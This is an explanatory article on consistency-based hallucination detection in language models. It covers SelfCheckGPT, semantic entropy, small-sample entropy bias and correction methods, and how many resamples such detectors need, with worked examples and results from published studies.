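# How many samples consistency-based hallucination detection needs, and what they cost

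## What does a consistency check do, and what does it spend?

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they generate text that is false or unsupported. Consistency-based hallucination detection is a family of methods for spotting answers that are likely to be wrong. Software sends the same question to the model several times and measures how much the answers disagree. A lot of disagreement counts as a sign of hallucination. The check needs no encyclopedia or human grader, so it works even when nobody at hand knows the answer. However, each extra answer costs money and may add delay, so users have to decide how many to generate.

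The word hallucination covers many kinds of failure, and resampling helps with only some of them. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focus on what they call confabulations, which are wrong claims that are also arbitrary, in that the answer changes with something irrelevant, such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). A consistency check will miss a wrong answer that the model repeats nearly every time, as Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work.

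### Why invented answers vary

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. When $T$ is close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and the model gives much the same answer on every run. When $T$ is 1, the software draws tokens with the probabilities that training produced. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same prompt can differ at any token, and an early difference (a month, a surname) usually affects everything after it. A resample is another answer drawn this way from the same model for the same prompt. The sample budget, N, is the number of resamples per question.

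How much the resamples differ in substance depends on how widely the model spreads its probability across possible answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data mentioned Messi many times puts most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", no profession is much more likely than the others, and the sampled word may well be false. In twenty runs, the first prompt should produce "footballer" nearly every time, while the second would produce several different professions.

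Kalai, Nachum and colleagues saw the same thing in a real model in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such errors depend on how often a fact occurs in the training data. Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong. Someone else's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves a lower bound on the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word.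 If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem covers how often a model errs, but explaining why the errors scatter takes a further argument. No pattern in the data predicts a stranger's birthday, so training does little to make one wrong date more likely than another. The probability spreads over many dates, and the sampled answers vary widely.

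### SelfCheckGPT: checking each sentence against the resamples

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for long answers, and tested it on 238 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, had written. The version that worked best goes like this:

1. Generate the main answer at temperature 0. This is the text the user would see.
2. Draw N resamples of the whole answer at temperature 1. In the main experiments N was 20.
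3. Split the main answer into sentences. For every sentence and every resample, ask a language model whether the resample supports the sentence.
4. Count each "yes" as 0, each "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and average over the resamples.

The score of sentence $i$ is $S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$, where $x_i^n$ is the 0, 0.5 or 1 from resample $n$. If 5 of 20 resamples support a sentence and the other 15 each give a 1, the sentence scores 15/20, or 0.75. A sentence that all 20 support scores 0. The passage's score is the mean of its sentence scores.

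Step 3 takes a lot of compute with a large model, so Manakul and colleagues also tried a small model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The score in this version is the average probability of contradiction, computed from the entailment and contradiction outputs alone. It did almost as well as the yes/no prompt, and they suggest that it could be the most practical version.

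The yes/no version has a problem with open-ended text, where a resample can fail to support a true sentence merely because it is about something else. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this when they regenerated sentences of biographies, and one attempt would describe the person's family and the next the person's profession. Such variation in topic has little to do with whether the facts are right.

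### Semantic entropy: counting meanings

Farquhar and colleagues start with short answers and use entropy, a standard measure of how widely a probability distribution is spread. Entropy over exact wordings is misleading because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three different answers. They therefore group the answers by meaning first, then compute the entropy of the groups.

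They draw ten answers at temperature 1 and one more at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt and grade as right or wrong. Then they sort the ten into semantic clusters, groups of answers with the same meaning. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each implies the other given the question, a test called two-way entailment. The software compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing cluster, and the answer either joins a cluster it matches or starts a new one. The entailment check can use a general language model (they mostly used GPT-3.5) or a smaller natural language inference (NLI) model.

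The two-way requirement is sometimes too strict. "1 October 1998" implies "1998", but not the reverse, so on a question about the launch of a television service, the software put the two answers into separate clusters and raised a false alarm. The judge can also group answers that differ. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford research group behind the method, describes a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, where the judge treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. The group advises anyone who wants to use the method in production to read some real clusters first.

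With the clusters in place, semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_i p(C_i)\,\ln p(C_i)$$

where $p(C_i)$ is the probability of cluster $i$. In the standard version, the software adds up the model's own probabilities for the answers in each cluster, adjusts them for length and rescales the totals to sum to one. Discrete semantic entropy dispenses with the model's probabilities and uses the share of answers in the cluster, $p(C_i) = n_i/N$. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

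Suppose ten answers to a question about when a bridge opened fall into three clusters: seven mean 1932, two mean 1934 and one means 1929. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The entropy is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. For ten answers, it ranges from 0, when all ten share one meaning, to $\ln 10$ (about 2.30), when each has a different meaning.

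To check a whole paragraph, Farquhar and colleagues avoid the family-or-profession problem by asking narrower questions. A language model breaks the paragraph into single factual claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times, which makes 18 new answers per claim. The software then computes the entropy of each question's three answers together with the original claim, and averages the results over the six questions.

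### From a score to a decision

Somebody has to set a threshold before the system can act on an entropy of 0.80. If the entropy is above the threshold, the system treats the answer as suspect and can decline to answer, warn the user, or consult a search engine. Otherwise, it returns the answer as usual.

| Sizes of the clusters (ten answers) | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
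|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | pass | pass |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | pass | pass |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | flag | pass |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | flag | flag |
| ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 | flag | flag |

The bridge question fails at the lower threshold and passes at the higher one. Neither result shows whether 1932 is correct, because the score applies to the question as a whole and the seven answers that agree may be the wrong ones.

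A lower threshold catches more errors but rejects more correct answers. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues shows this trade-off with about the smallest check possible. The model answers twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Two answers can only have an entropy of 0 or 0.69, so there is only one threshold to choose. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the published scores imply that the check reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, they imply that wrong answers fell from about 30% to 20% and correct ones from 37% to 34%. Whether the check is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

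Researchers mostly compare detectors using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two wrong answers have entropy scores of 1.28 and 0.80, and three right ones have 0, 0.33 and 0.90. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

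Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and question sets, against 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. They regard their results as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations, because the wrong answers in the test include consistent errors, which it isn't meant to catch. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors under one protocol, with five resamples for those that need them. On question answering with four open-weight models, semantic entropy averaged between 0.59 and 0.66, and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT between 0.63 and 0.74. The models, questions and number of samples all differ between the two studies, so the gap has no single obvious cause, but a developer can't assume that semantic entropy will reach 0.79 in a new setting.

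### What the provider has to expose

Most customers use a commercial model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt from the customer's program and returns the model's output. The checks a customer can run depend on what else the API returns. Li and colleagues sort detectors into black-box, gray-box and white-box methods, which correspond to three levels of access. Text-only access provides only the answer. Log-probability access adds the probabilities of the generated tokens. Full access includes the model's weights and its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while generating each token.

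SelfCheckGPT and discrete semantic entropy need only the model's text output. Standard semantic entropy also needs log-probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues introduced the discrete version because GPT-4 did not expose these when they ran their experiments. None of these methods needs the full model access that detectors reading hidden states require.

The text-only case is common. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, customers can't set the temperature or get log-probabilities while a model's reasoning is on. They can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two are always text-only. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires customers to leave the temperature and related sampling settings out of their requests. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, customers must either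 set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it out, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page.

None of this prevents resampling, because both procedures draw their resamples at temperature 1. But the customer loses the low-temperature main answer. On such a model, the user sees another random draw, which may come from a minority cluster.

### What a check spends

A consistency check requires the original answer, which the user needed anyway, plus N resamples. Each resample is a complete answer, and a model that reasons before it replies has to reason afresh every time. Li and colleagues found that the detectors that rely on repeated generation consistently required more computation than those that reuse a single generation.

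Finally, a consistency check makes comparison calls, in which a model judges whether two texts agree, contradict each other or mean the same. SelfCheckGPT makes one call for every pairing of a sentence with a resample, so long answers need many calls. In semantic entropy, the number depends on how much the answers differ. Ten answers require 9 pairs if they all agree, because each new answer is compared with a single cluster, and 45 if they all differ, because each is compared with every earlier cluster. The calculation therefore needs the most comparisons on questions where the model confabulates most. OATML put the whole procedure, with about five samples, at roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer.

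A small NLI model on the developer's own computer can make the comparisons instead of the model under test, so only the resamples have to come from the provider.

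## Why can a handful of samples mislead?

A few sampled answers can agree by chance. Suppose a model gives its most common answer, counting by meaning, with probability $p$ on each run. The runs are independent, so all $N$ resamples share that meaning with probability $p^N$. When $p$ is 0.8, one run in five gives a different answer, yet five resamples all give the usual answer 33% of the time, and ten do so 11% of the time. The formula holds whether the usual answer is right or wrong. When it is wrong and every resample repeats it, a consistency check misses the error.

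For a 95% chance of at least one differing answer, $N$ must satisfy $1 - p^N \ge 0.95$, or $N \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln p$. When $p$ is close to 1, this minimum is roughly $3/(1-p)$.

| Probability of the leading meaning | All agree, N = 5 | All agree, N = 10 | All agree, N = 20 | Resamples for a 95% chance of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | 9 |
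| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |

Ten matching answers are fairly weak evidence that a model gives the same answer almost every time. A model that departs from its usual answer 25% of the time would produce ten matching answers more than one time in twenty. A model that departs from its usual answer 45% of the time would produce five matching answers more than one time in twenty.

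### Why entropy from counts comes out too low

Even when some answers differ, the entropy of the cluster counts is too low on average. If a model gives two answers equally often, the true entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. With two resamples, the score is 0 if they agree, which happens half the time, and 0.69 if they differ. The average score is 0.35, half the true value.

Even though the cluster shares are correct on average, the average entropy calculated from them can be too low. The entropy function is concave, meaning it curves downwards, so the errors from overestimating and underestimating a share don't cancel. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) derive this result in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average.

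They also derive the oldest repair, the Miller–Madow correction. If the model can express K meanings, the shortfall is about

$$\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

and the correction adds this amount back. With two meanings at 80% and 20%, the true entropy is 0.50. Averaging over every possible outcome of ten resamples gives 0.44, a shortfall of 0.06, where the formula predicts 0.05. With five resamples the average is 0.38, a shortfall of 0.12, where the formula predicts 0.10.

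At small N the correction is limited. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which uses five completions per reasoning step, puts it at 0.1 nats when two distinct answers appear and at most 0.4 when all five differ. Those figures use the number of distinct answers observed because the true K is unknown. If a model spreads its probability evenly over fifty meanings, as it might when asked for a stranger's birthday, the true entropy is $\ln 50$, or 3.91 nats. An estimate from ten resamples can't exceed 2.30, and the correction for ten observed clusters raises that only to 2.75.

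The same shortage of data limits more elaborate formulas. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that entropy estimated from counts is guaranteed to converge on the true value only when samples far outnumber categories. A consistency check with ten resamples and an unknown number of possible meanings has no such guarantee. Bayesian estimators are meant to make up for the missing data with prior assumptions about the distribution.

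### Unseen meanings as unseen species

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) treats resampling a model's answers as the same problem the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet faced in the early 1940s: after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, how many new species would another two years bring? Each answer is a captured animal, and each meaning is a species. The "semantic alphabet size" is the number of meanings the model could express in reply to the question, including those that haven't yet appeared in the samples.

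Resampling can miss some meanings even when there are only a few. Suppose there are five and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. Ten resamples then miss about one of the five on average.

The **Good–Turing estimate** uses singletons, the meanings that appear exactly once among the N answers. If any one of those answers had come last, its meaning would have been new only if it was a singleton. The number of singletons divided by the number of answers, $f_1/N$, therefore estimates the chance that the next answer will have a new meaning. The remainder, $1 - f_1/N$, estimates coverage, the share of the model's probability that belongs to meanings already seen.

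McCabe and colleagues turn this into a count of meanings by dividing the number of observed clusters, $k$, by the coverage:

$$\hat{S}_{GT} = \frac{kN}{N - f_1}$$

In the earlier bridge example, the ten answers fell into clusters of seven, two and one. There is one singleton, so the coverage is 0.9 and the estimate is 3/0.9, or about 3.3 meanings.

The division assumes that the share of probability seen equals the share of meanings seen, which is wrong when some meanings are rare. If one meaning has 90% of the probability and ten others have 1% each, a typical sample of ten answers has nine in one cluster and one in another. The formula then estimates 2.2 meanings when there are 11. It also fails at both extremes. With no singletons, it adds nothing to the observed count, so ten unanimous answers give an estimate of one meaning. With ten singletons, it divides by zero.

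**The spectral estimate.** This one, which McCabe and colleagues take from earlier work by Lin and colleagues, skips the clusters. An NLI model gives the probability that each answer entails each other answer. The software averages the two directions and treats the results as the strengths of links in a network of answers. It then computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how tightly the network holds together, and adds them up as follows:

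$$U_{EigV} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_i)$$

If the answers form separate groups, with perfect links within each group and none between them, the sum equals the number of groups. Weaker links can give fractional values. For example, suppose every pair among ten answers has the same link strength and each answer has a link of strength 1 to itself. The sum is 1 when all the links are perfect, 1.10 when the strength is 0.9, 1.56 when it is 0.6, and 10 when it is 0. The spectral estimate can therefore distinguish between two questions that each produce a single cluster of answers, if the NLI model is less sure about one of them. However, the estimate can be lower than the number of clusters already observed.

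**The hybrid.** McCabe and colleagues use the larger of the two estimates, or the spectral one alone when every answer is a singleton. They then feed the result, $\hat{S}$, into an entropy formula that the ecologists Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published in 2003:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{q_i \ln q_i}{1-(1-q_i)^N}, \qquad q_i = \frac{k}{\hat{S}} \cdot \frac{n_i}{N}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of answers in cluster $i$. The factor $k/\hat{S}$ shrinks each observed share to leave some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability $q_i$ appears at least once in N samples. Dividing by it gives extra weight to rare meanings that appeared, to account for similarly rare ones that didn't.

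For the bridge question, if the spectral estimate is no higher than 3.3, the shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 shrink to 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. The three terms, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.35, add up to an entropy of 1.00, compared with 0.80 from the plain counts and 0.90 with the Miller–Madow correction. The hybrid can also exceed the plain-count maximum for ten answers. If all ten differ and the spectral estimate is ten, the hybrid gives 3.54 instead of 2.30.

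The formula in effect assumes that a lone dissenting answer stands for other rare answers that were not sampled. It gives a nine-to-one split a score of 0.53 instead of 0.33. That is close to the true entropy (0.56) for the model with ten rare alternatives at 1% each. But if the model has only one alternative, at 1%, the true entropy is 0.06 and the hybrid score is about nine times too high.

### How much the hybrid improves the estimate

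No true entropy figure exists for a real model, so McCabe and colleagues tested the hybrid against the standard version of semantic entropy, computed with token probabilities from 100 samples. To support this choice, they show that each further batch of ten answers adds little new information well before the hundredth answer. They then measured how far estimates from ten samples were from this reference.

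The experiment covered five open-weight models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets:

- HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.
- SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set.
- BioASQ, a biomedical set with up to 15 reference answers per question.
- POTATO, 131 questions that McCabe and colleagues generated with GPT-4-turbo so that each has several right answers. One asks for a piece by Beethoven, who wrote hundreds.

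The table gives the mean squared error of three estimators, in the order plain counts / Chao–Shen with Good–Turing coverage / hybrid.

| Question set | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.46 / 0.39 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.47 / 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.68 / 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 0.60 / 0.50 | 1.37 / 0.86 / 0.68 | 1.43 / 0.91 / 0.75 |
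| POTATO | 0.39 / 0.30 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.24 | 0.62 / 0.51 / 0.42 | 1.71 / 0.94 / 0.71 | 1.91 / 1.58 / 0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64 / 0.96 / 0.78 | 1.79 / 1.10 / 0.69 | 1.68 / 1.06 / 0.80 | 2.04 / 1.31 / 0.73 | 1.82 / 0.99 / 0.83 |

The hybrid has the lowest error in all twenty cells, 31% to 64% below that of the plain counts. Its advantage over Chao–Shen must come from the spectral estimate, because the two formulas are identical whenever the Good–Turing estimate is larger. The remaining error is still large. For Mistral on BioASQ, the root mean squared error falls from 1.43 to 0.85, which is more than the bridge question's entire score.

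Token probabilities don't remove the bias. McCabe and colleagues found that, with few samples, standard semantic entropy underestimates entropy by about as much as the discrete version. The two versions assign nearly the same probabilities to the clusters, and a meaning that never appears in the samples contributes nothing to either. Missing meanings may also make the 100-sample reference somewhat low for questions with very many possible answers.

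The assumption about lone answers sometimes fails in practice. On three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 12B had an entropy below 0.05, but a rare second meaning happened to appear among its first ten samples. The hybrid overestimated the entropy of these questions at least tenfold, even when it used all 100 samples.

Clustering errors counteract the downward bias from small samples. When a human annotator judged that all of GPT-4o-mini's answers to a question meant the same thing, McCabe and colleagues' NLI clustering still separated about 11% of the pairs. Each false split adds entropy, and a single answer wrongly split from the rest counts as a new meaning in the Good–Turing formula. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that the whole procedure may therefore not be biased downwards, even though the formula in its last step is.

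Coverage-based corrections can also fail unnoticed. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), an analysis of neural networks, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits in the best-sampled settings. In settings with too little data, it averaged 3.7 bits and drove the corrected values below zero, which is easy to notice. The coverage-based Chao–Shen correction, in the worst-sampled settings, left the estimate within 0.06 bits of the ceiling that also limits the uncorrected value, so a user would have no reason to suspect a problem.

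### Why a better estimate may not detect more errors

A hallucination detector has to score wrong answers higher than right ones, and AUROC measures only that order. Halving every score would make the entropy estimates badly wrong but leave the AUROC unchanged. Bias therefore matters for detection only if it changes the order. The small-sample bias tends to be largest on questions whose sampled answers have many different meanings, and these questions usually still score high.

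Chance agreement among samples hurts detection more than bias does here, because it creates ties. Suppose the model always repeats itself on questions it gets right, and gives its leading answer with probability $p = 0.8$ on questions it gets wrong. Detection then fails only for wrong answers whose $N$ resamples all agree, since their estimated entropy is zero, the same as for every right answer. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it equals $1 - p^N/2$, which is 0.84 with five resamples and 0.95 with ten. The Miller–Madow and Chao–Shen corrections can't improve on this, because both still estimate zero entropy when all the resamples agree.

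A correction that uses only cluster sizes generally has little information to work with. Ignoring which meaning is which, ten answers can split into clusters in only 42 ways, and five answers in only seven. The correction can't separate two questions with the same pattern, but it can change how the patterns rank. For example, plain entropy ranks a split of 6 and 4 (0.67) above a split of 8, 1 and 1 (0.64), while Chao–Shen ranks the second (1.00) above the first (0.68). Whether that helps depends on which pattern more often goes with a wrong answer, which can't be determined from theorems about entropy.

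McCabe and colleagues' detection results support this. They compared eleven methods by AUROC, treated each comparison on a given model and question set as a match, and computed a range of plausible ranks for each method.

| Method | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|
| Spectral count of meanings | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy (entropy of a matrix of similarities between answers) | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count of meanings | 1–4 |
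| Predictive entropy (from token probabilities) | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | 4–5 |
| Semantic nearest neighbor entropy (from word overlap between answers) | 6 |
| Number of clusters; Good–Turing count; plain count entropy; Chao–Shen entropy; standard semantic entropy | 7–11 |

Chao–Shen estimated entropy with less error than plain counts in every cell of the error table, by as much as 46%, but the ranking doesn't show a clear difference between the two as detectors. The hybrid entropy improves both estimation and detection. However, two of the top three methods count meanings without estimating entropy. The top six methods all use information that plain cluster sizes leave out, such as how strongly one answer entails another. This suggests that the hybrid's better detection comes mostly from the extra information in its spectral part, and little from removing bias.

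A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) propose another small-sample entropy estimator and compare it with seven others on simulated data. With ten samples and more than ten equally likely categories, the typical error was 1.35 for the James–Stein estimator, 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 for SENECA. They then used the estimators to detect wrong answers from five language models on six question sets. These three and two others all did better than plain count entropy, but their overall AUROCs were within about 0.00055 of one another. James–Stein was practically as good at detection as SENECA, despite having almost three times the error in simulation. The spectral count came first again, followed by the hybrid entropy and a version of SENECA that incorporates the spectral count. McCabe and Huang note that detection is a ranking task and doesn't strictly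 test entropy estimation.

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit depends on N. Its estimator, SHADE, also combines a Good–Turing estimate with a spectral one. At every N reported, SHADE came closer than the plain cluster count to the number of meanings in 100 samples. With five samples, it also detected errors better than plain entropy (mean AUROC 0.694 against 0.671), but with ten, plain entropy did better (0.705 against 0.694). The comparison with entropy needs some caution because the paper gives different scores for "plugin" entropy and discrete semantic entropy, although the two names normally refer to the same calculation.

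On newer commercial models, the hybrid entropy has made almost no difference. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested it on seven question sets in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). With GPT-5.4, its AUROC was within about 0.01 of plain count entropy's on six sets and 0.025 lower on the seventh, which has only 30 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC was higher on some sets and lower on others, but never by more than 0.035. One reason is that for many of the hallucinated answers, every resample fell into one cluster, so a count-based correction had nothing to correct. Another may be their version of the spectral estimate. It counts the eigenvalues below a cutoff of 0.1, so it loses most of the in-between values that could separate one question with unanimous answers from another.

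Even the exact entropy would be an imperfect detector, because it measures how much the answers vary, and a question can have several right answers. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The answers 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. The exact entropy would be high for this question, causing a false alarm.

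### When the size of the score matters

Accuracy matters more when software compares the entropy with a fixed threshold. With the same model, the question with an 80/20 split has an average plain entropy of 0.44 with ten resamples and 0.38 with five. A developer who sets a threshold at N = 10 and later switches to five to save money will therefore flag fewer answers, including fewer wrong ones, unless they also lower the threshold.

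Bias can also change the order of the scores when the number of resamples varies between questions, as it does if the software stops early on easy ones. For a given number of meanings, the first-order bias with five resamples is four times the bias with twenty. If the model is equally uncertain on two questions, the one with fewer resamples would therefore look less uncertain on average.

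## How many samples have detectors needed in experiments?

Most experiments use 5, 10 or 20 resamples per question. The use of 20 began with SelfCheckGPT, in which Manakul and colleagues drew 20 resamples for each of 238 GPT-3 passages. They then tested how well the scores ranked the passages by accuracy with fewer resamples. The ranking improved steadily as they added resamples, but by less each time.

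With ChatGPT answering the yes/no prompt, the correlation between passage scores and human judgments was 0.78 with 20 resamples and 0.76 with four. Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-3 made a larger difference, lowering the correlation with four resamples to 0.73. ChatGPT with four resamples also did better than the NLI model with 20 (0.74).

A passage score is an average over about eight sentences, so four resamples give about 32 judgments per passage. A sentence gets only four, which makes its score much noisier. The loss from using few samples, which is small for passages, may therefore be larger for sentences.

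Ten samples became customary after the 2024 work on semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question for sentence-length answers from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, and three new answers per question for GPT-4's biographies. They based both choices on analyses in the paper's supplement, which also discusses computing costs and how many answers reliable clustering needs. The main results all use these settings, so they don't show how well five or twenty answers would have worked. Even with three answers per question, the biography check needs 18 new answers per claim, or roughly 130 per biography at about seven claims each.

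Five samples are now common too. For example, in *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o solve each of 998 problems from a school mathematics competition five times. One solution was the answer under test, and the other four were resamples. They didn't vary this number, so their results don't show whether more resamples would have helped.

### Long answers: most of the gain comes by five

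In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) varied the number of resamples from 1 to 20. Their detector breaks an answer into facts, each made up of two things and a relation between them, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). One version counts the resamples that contain exactly the same fact. Two others use Llama 3.1 70B to check whether each resample supports the fact. A sentence's score is the average or the highest of its facts' scores.

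On the SelfCheckGPT passages, detection improved sharply up to about five resamples and only modestly from five to 20. The SelfCheckGPT method, run in the same experiment, improved in much the same way.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about science and geography, with ten resamples each. Detectors that compared sentences or claims with the resamples improved negligibly beyond five resamples. The two Gemini models reason before answering by default, so the result isn't limited to older, non-reasoning models. However, the 400 questions cover the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles, and less familiar topics might need a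 different number of resamples.

### Why more samples lowered one score

Sawczyn and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a second dataset, FavaMultiSamples, where the score for detecting hallucinations fell as the number of resamples rose. The dataset contains 460 passages that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B wrote in response to varied requests for information. About 22% of its sentences contain a hallucination, compared with 73% in the SelfCheckGPT passages.

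They suggest that with few resamples, a detector mistakes ordinary variation, such as a change of topic, for hallucination. With more resamples, the scores become more cautious and better calibrated, meaning they match the actual error rate more closely. They think this dataset shows the effect because its sentences are shorter and contain fewer facts.

Better calibration would explain why the scores fall, but not why detection gets worse, because the metric, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. The dataset's statistics also give little support to the point about length. Its sentences are longer on average than those in the SelfCheckGPT passages (30 tokens against 23) and contain only slightly fewer facts (3.0 against 3.2).

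The metric may be the better explanation. Sawczyn and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging a sentence changes. They acknowledge that a detector can get a large area by giving every sentence the same score.

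Tied scores can have this effect when the software joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines. Suppose a detector with one resample scores each sentence 0 or 1, and its flags catch 60% of the hallucinated sentences with 40% precision. Joining that single point by straight lines to the starting point (100% precision at zero recall) and the end point (22% precision at full recall) gives an area of 0.54. A stepwise calculation, without interpolation, gives 0.33. With 20 resamples there are more distinct scores and so more points, which means the lines inflate the area less, and the measured area can fall even if the detector has improved.

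The results for the version that counts exact matches, which probably produces many ties, fit this account. It had the largest area for finding hallucinated sentences (48.5 out of 100, against 46.9 for SelfCheckGPT). For finding accurate sentences, it scored 80.2, barely above random guessing at 78.3, while SelfCheckGPT scored 88.4.

The GPT-3.5 version that wrote some of the passages was no longer available, so Sawczyn and colleagues resampled from a later version. The change of model may explain some of the disagreement.

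### Short answers and reasoning models: gains up to about ten

*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduced RACE, a detector for models that write out their reasoning before answering. RACE compares both the reasoning and the final answers across resamples. The paper compared it with SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that also considers how similar the answers within each cluster are. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, both detectors improved with more resamples, up to about 11. The main experiments used five, so they may understate how well either detector can perform.

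In Pan and colleagues' results, plain entropy also improved from 5 to 10 samples, but SHADE did not. Pawar and colleagues found no consistent gain from increasing the number of responses from 3 to 20.

| Detector | Task | Resamples compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, yes/no prompt | Ranking GPT-3 passages | 4 and 20 | Correlation 0.76 and 0.78 |
| FactSelfCheck | Sentences in the same passages | 1 to 20 | Sharp gain to 5, modest gain to 20 |
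| FactSelfCheck | Sentences in FavaMultiSamples | 1 to 20 | Hallucination score falls |
| Comparison of claims or sentences with resamples | Long answers from five models | Up to 10 | Negligible gain beyond 5 |
| RACE and SINdex | NQ-Open | Past 5 | Peak at about 11 |
| Plain entropy | Error detection | 5 and 10 | AUROC 0.671 and 0.705 |
| SHADE | Error detection | 5 and 10 | AUROC 0.694 at both |

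### Why the curves flatten, and where

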